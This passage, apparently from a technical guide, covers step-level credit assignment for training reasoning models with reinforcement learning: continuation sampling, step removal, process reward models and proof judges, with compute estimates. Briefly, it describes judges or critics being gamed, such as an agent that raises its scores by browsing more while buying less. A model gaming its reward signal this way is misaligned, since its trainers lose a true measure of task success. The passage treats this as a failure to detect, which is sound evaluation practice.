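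For long solutions that revisit their own steps, it is best to sample continuations from only a few points. Removing a step works poorly here because the same result often appears elsewhere in the solution. Zhang lists VinePPO as a candidate for hard competition problems, but Guo and colleagues consider it impractical for long reasoning. The 8 million tokens calculated above support their view.

Sampling solutions in a tree is more practical. *TreeRL* (2025) reports getting step-level scores with the same inference compute as sampling independent solutions. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) estimated advantages from a tree of 15 solutions but trained on only eight of them, and pass rates rose on three benchmarks.

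A process reward model trained on continuation labels is a riskier choice for these solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that such labels overrate steps when the model reflects and corrects itself, and that they depend heavily on which policy generates the continuations. Scores from continuations are unreliable if new random seeds change which steps score highest. If nearly every continuation succeeds, the differences between step scores are probably noise, and the problem is too easy to be worth scoring.

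For code, it is reasonable to sample continuations from the ends of functions or other complete blocks and run the tests on each finished program. The tests check whether all the parts work together, and the model can adapt the later code to the earlier code. Step removal is less suitable because there is no short answer to measure, and its weights brought no lasting benefit on programming problems. The evidence for continuations is also limited, since VinePPO and SPO were tested on mathematics, although *TreeRL* included code benchmarks. If programs from every starting point fail the tests, all the values are zero and the method can't distinguish between the steps. Easier problems or uniform credit would then be a better use of the computation.

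Proofs need a process reward model or a judge that checks whether each step is valid. Step removal is unsuitable because the problem already states the conclusion, so the model may assign it a high probability whatever the proof contains. Value estimates from continuations can also miss an invalid step, because a later argument can work around it. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify the steps instead.

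The judge's instructions affect the scores. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) prompts the judge to mark a step wrong if it relies on an earlier error, even if the step's own logic is sound. An error in step 3 of a 20-step proof could therefore lead the judge to mark 18 steps wrong, although only one needs repair. Under this rule, the position of the first error is more useful than the average score. A team can test the judge by inserting known errors into valid proofs. The judge is failing if it often misses these errors, or if its scores rise during training while experts find no fewer mistakes.

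Labelling by continuations doesn't work when an agent's environment can't be restored. If the agent talks to real users, for example, each continuation would need the same user in the same state of mind. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends asking a language-model judge to score the recorded conversation up to each point. These labels are noisier, and the paper suggests calibrating the judge or combining several judgments. Another option is to train a critic on recorded attempts. Zhang cites AgentPRM, which learns values from successive turns and has a reported sample efficiency eight times that of labelling by continuations.

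Some environments can be restored, but each reset takes seconds to minutes, according to Zhang. With 50 turns and eight continuations per turn, one attempt needs 400 resets, or more than three hours of machine time at 30 seconds each. A judge or critic may be the only practical choice here too, but a few restored states are still useful for checking its scores. The judge or critic is failing if the agent takes high-scoring actions more and more often without completing more tasks. Fan and colleagues' shopping agent, for example, browsed more but bought less.

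### Removal first, continuations second

A combined scheme uses removal to choose a few steps, then spends the continuations on those. For the solution with 20,000 tokens and 100 steps, removal reads 2 million tokens, or about 1 million with caching. The team keeps the five steps with the largest effects in either direction and samples 80 continuations before and after each one. If the steps are spread evenly, this generates

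5 × 2 × 80 × 10,000 = 8 million tokens

This requires as much generation as eight continuations at every step, but it reduces the standard error of each chosen step's advantage from about 0.25 to 0.08. An advantage of 0.3 is then clearly distinguishable from zero.

The scheme measures advantages only for the steps that the screen keeps. In the earlier egg problem, deleting "6 × 4 = 24" lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.35, so a screen that keeps one step would choose this one, which has an advantage of +0.20. The screen would drop the check in step 4, which has an advantage of +0.45, because step 5 repeats its result. It would probably also drop the error in step 3, which has an advantage of −0.30, because step 4 corrects it before the model answers.

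Similarly, the screen can easily miss a plan, because deleting the sentence that proposed it may change little once the later text has carried it out. In a failed solution, the screen can also miss a good idea that the model abandoned, because the wrong answer never depended on it.

The continuations partly check the screen, because the ten values around the five chosen steps also measure the change across the stretches between them. Suppose the value is 0.40 after step 20 and 0.75 before step 45, with no chosen step in between. Steps 21 to 44 then raised the chance of success by 0.35, so the screen missed something. You can narrow this down to one step by repeatedly halving the stretch and keeping the half with the larger change. This requires estimating the value at five more points, which takes about 5 million more tokens. The check can still miss steps whose effects cancel. Steps 3 and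 4 of the egg problem together raise the value by only 0.15, which is less than two standard errors here.

The policy's own token probabilities can also be used to screen steps, with almost no extra compute. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* branches where the next-token distribution has the highest entropy, ignoring the last 20 percent of the solution. This could catch an uncertain choice, such as writing 62 instead of 72, even if the model corrects it later. It also flags places where the model is only choosing between synonyms, so it is better used alongside step removal than in place of it.

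Probabilities can also rule steps out, because a step's advantage, like a token's, is at most one minus the probability of its exact text. Small uncertainties in wording add up over a step, which limits how many steps this rule excludes. A step of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of 0.36, so its advantage could be as large as 0.64.
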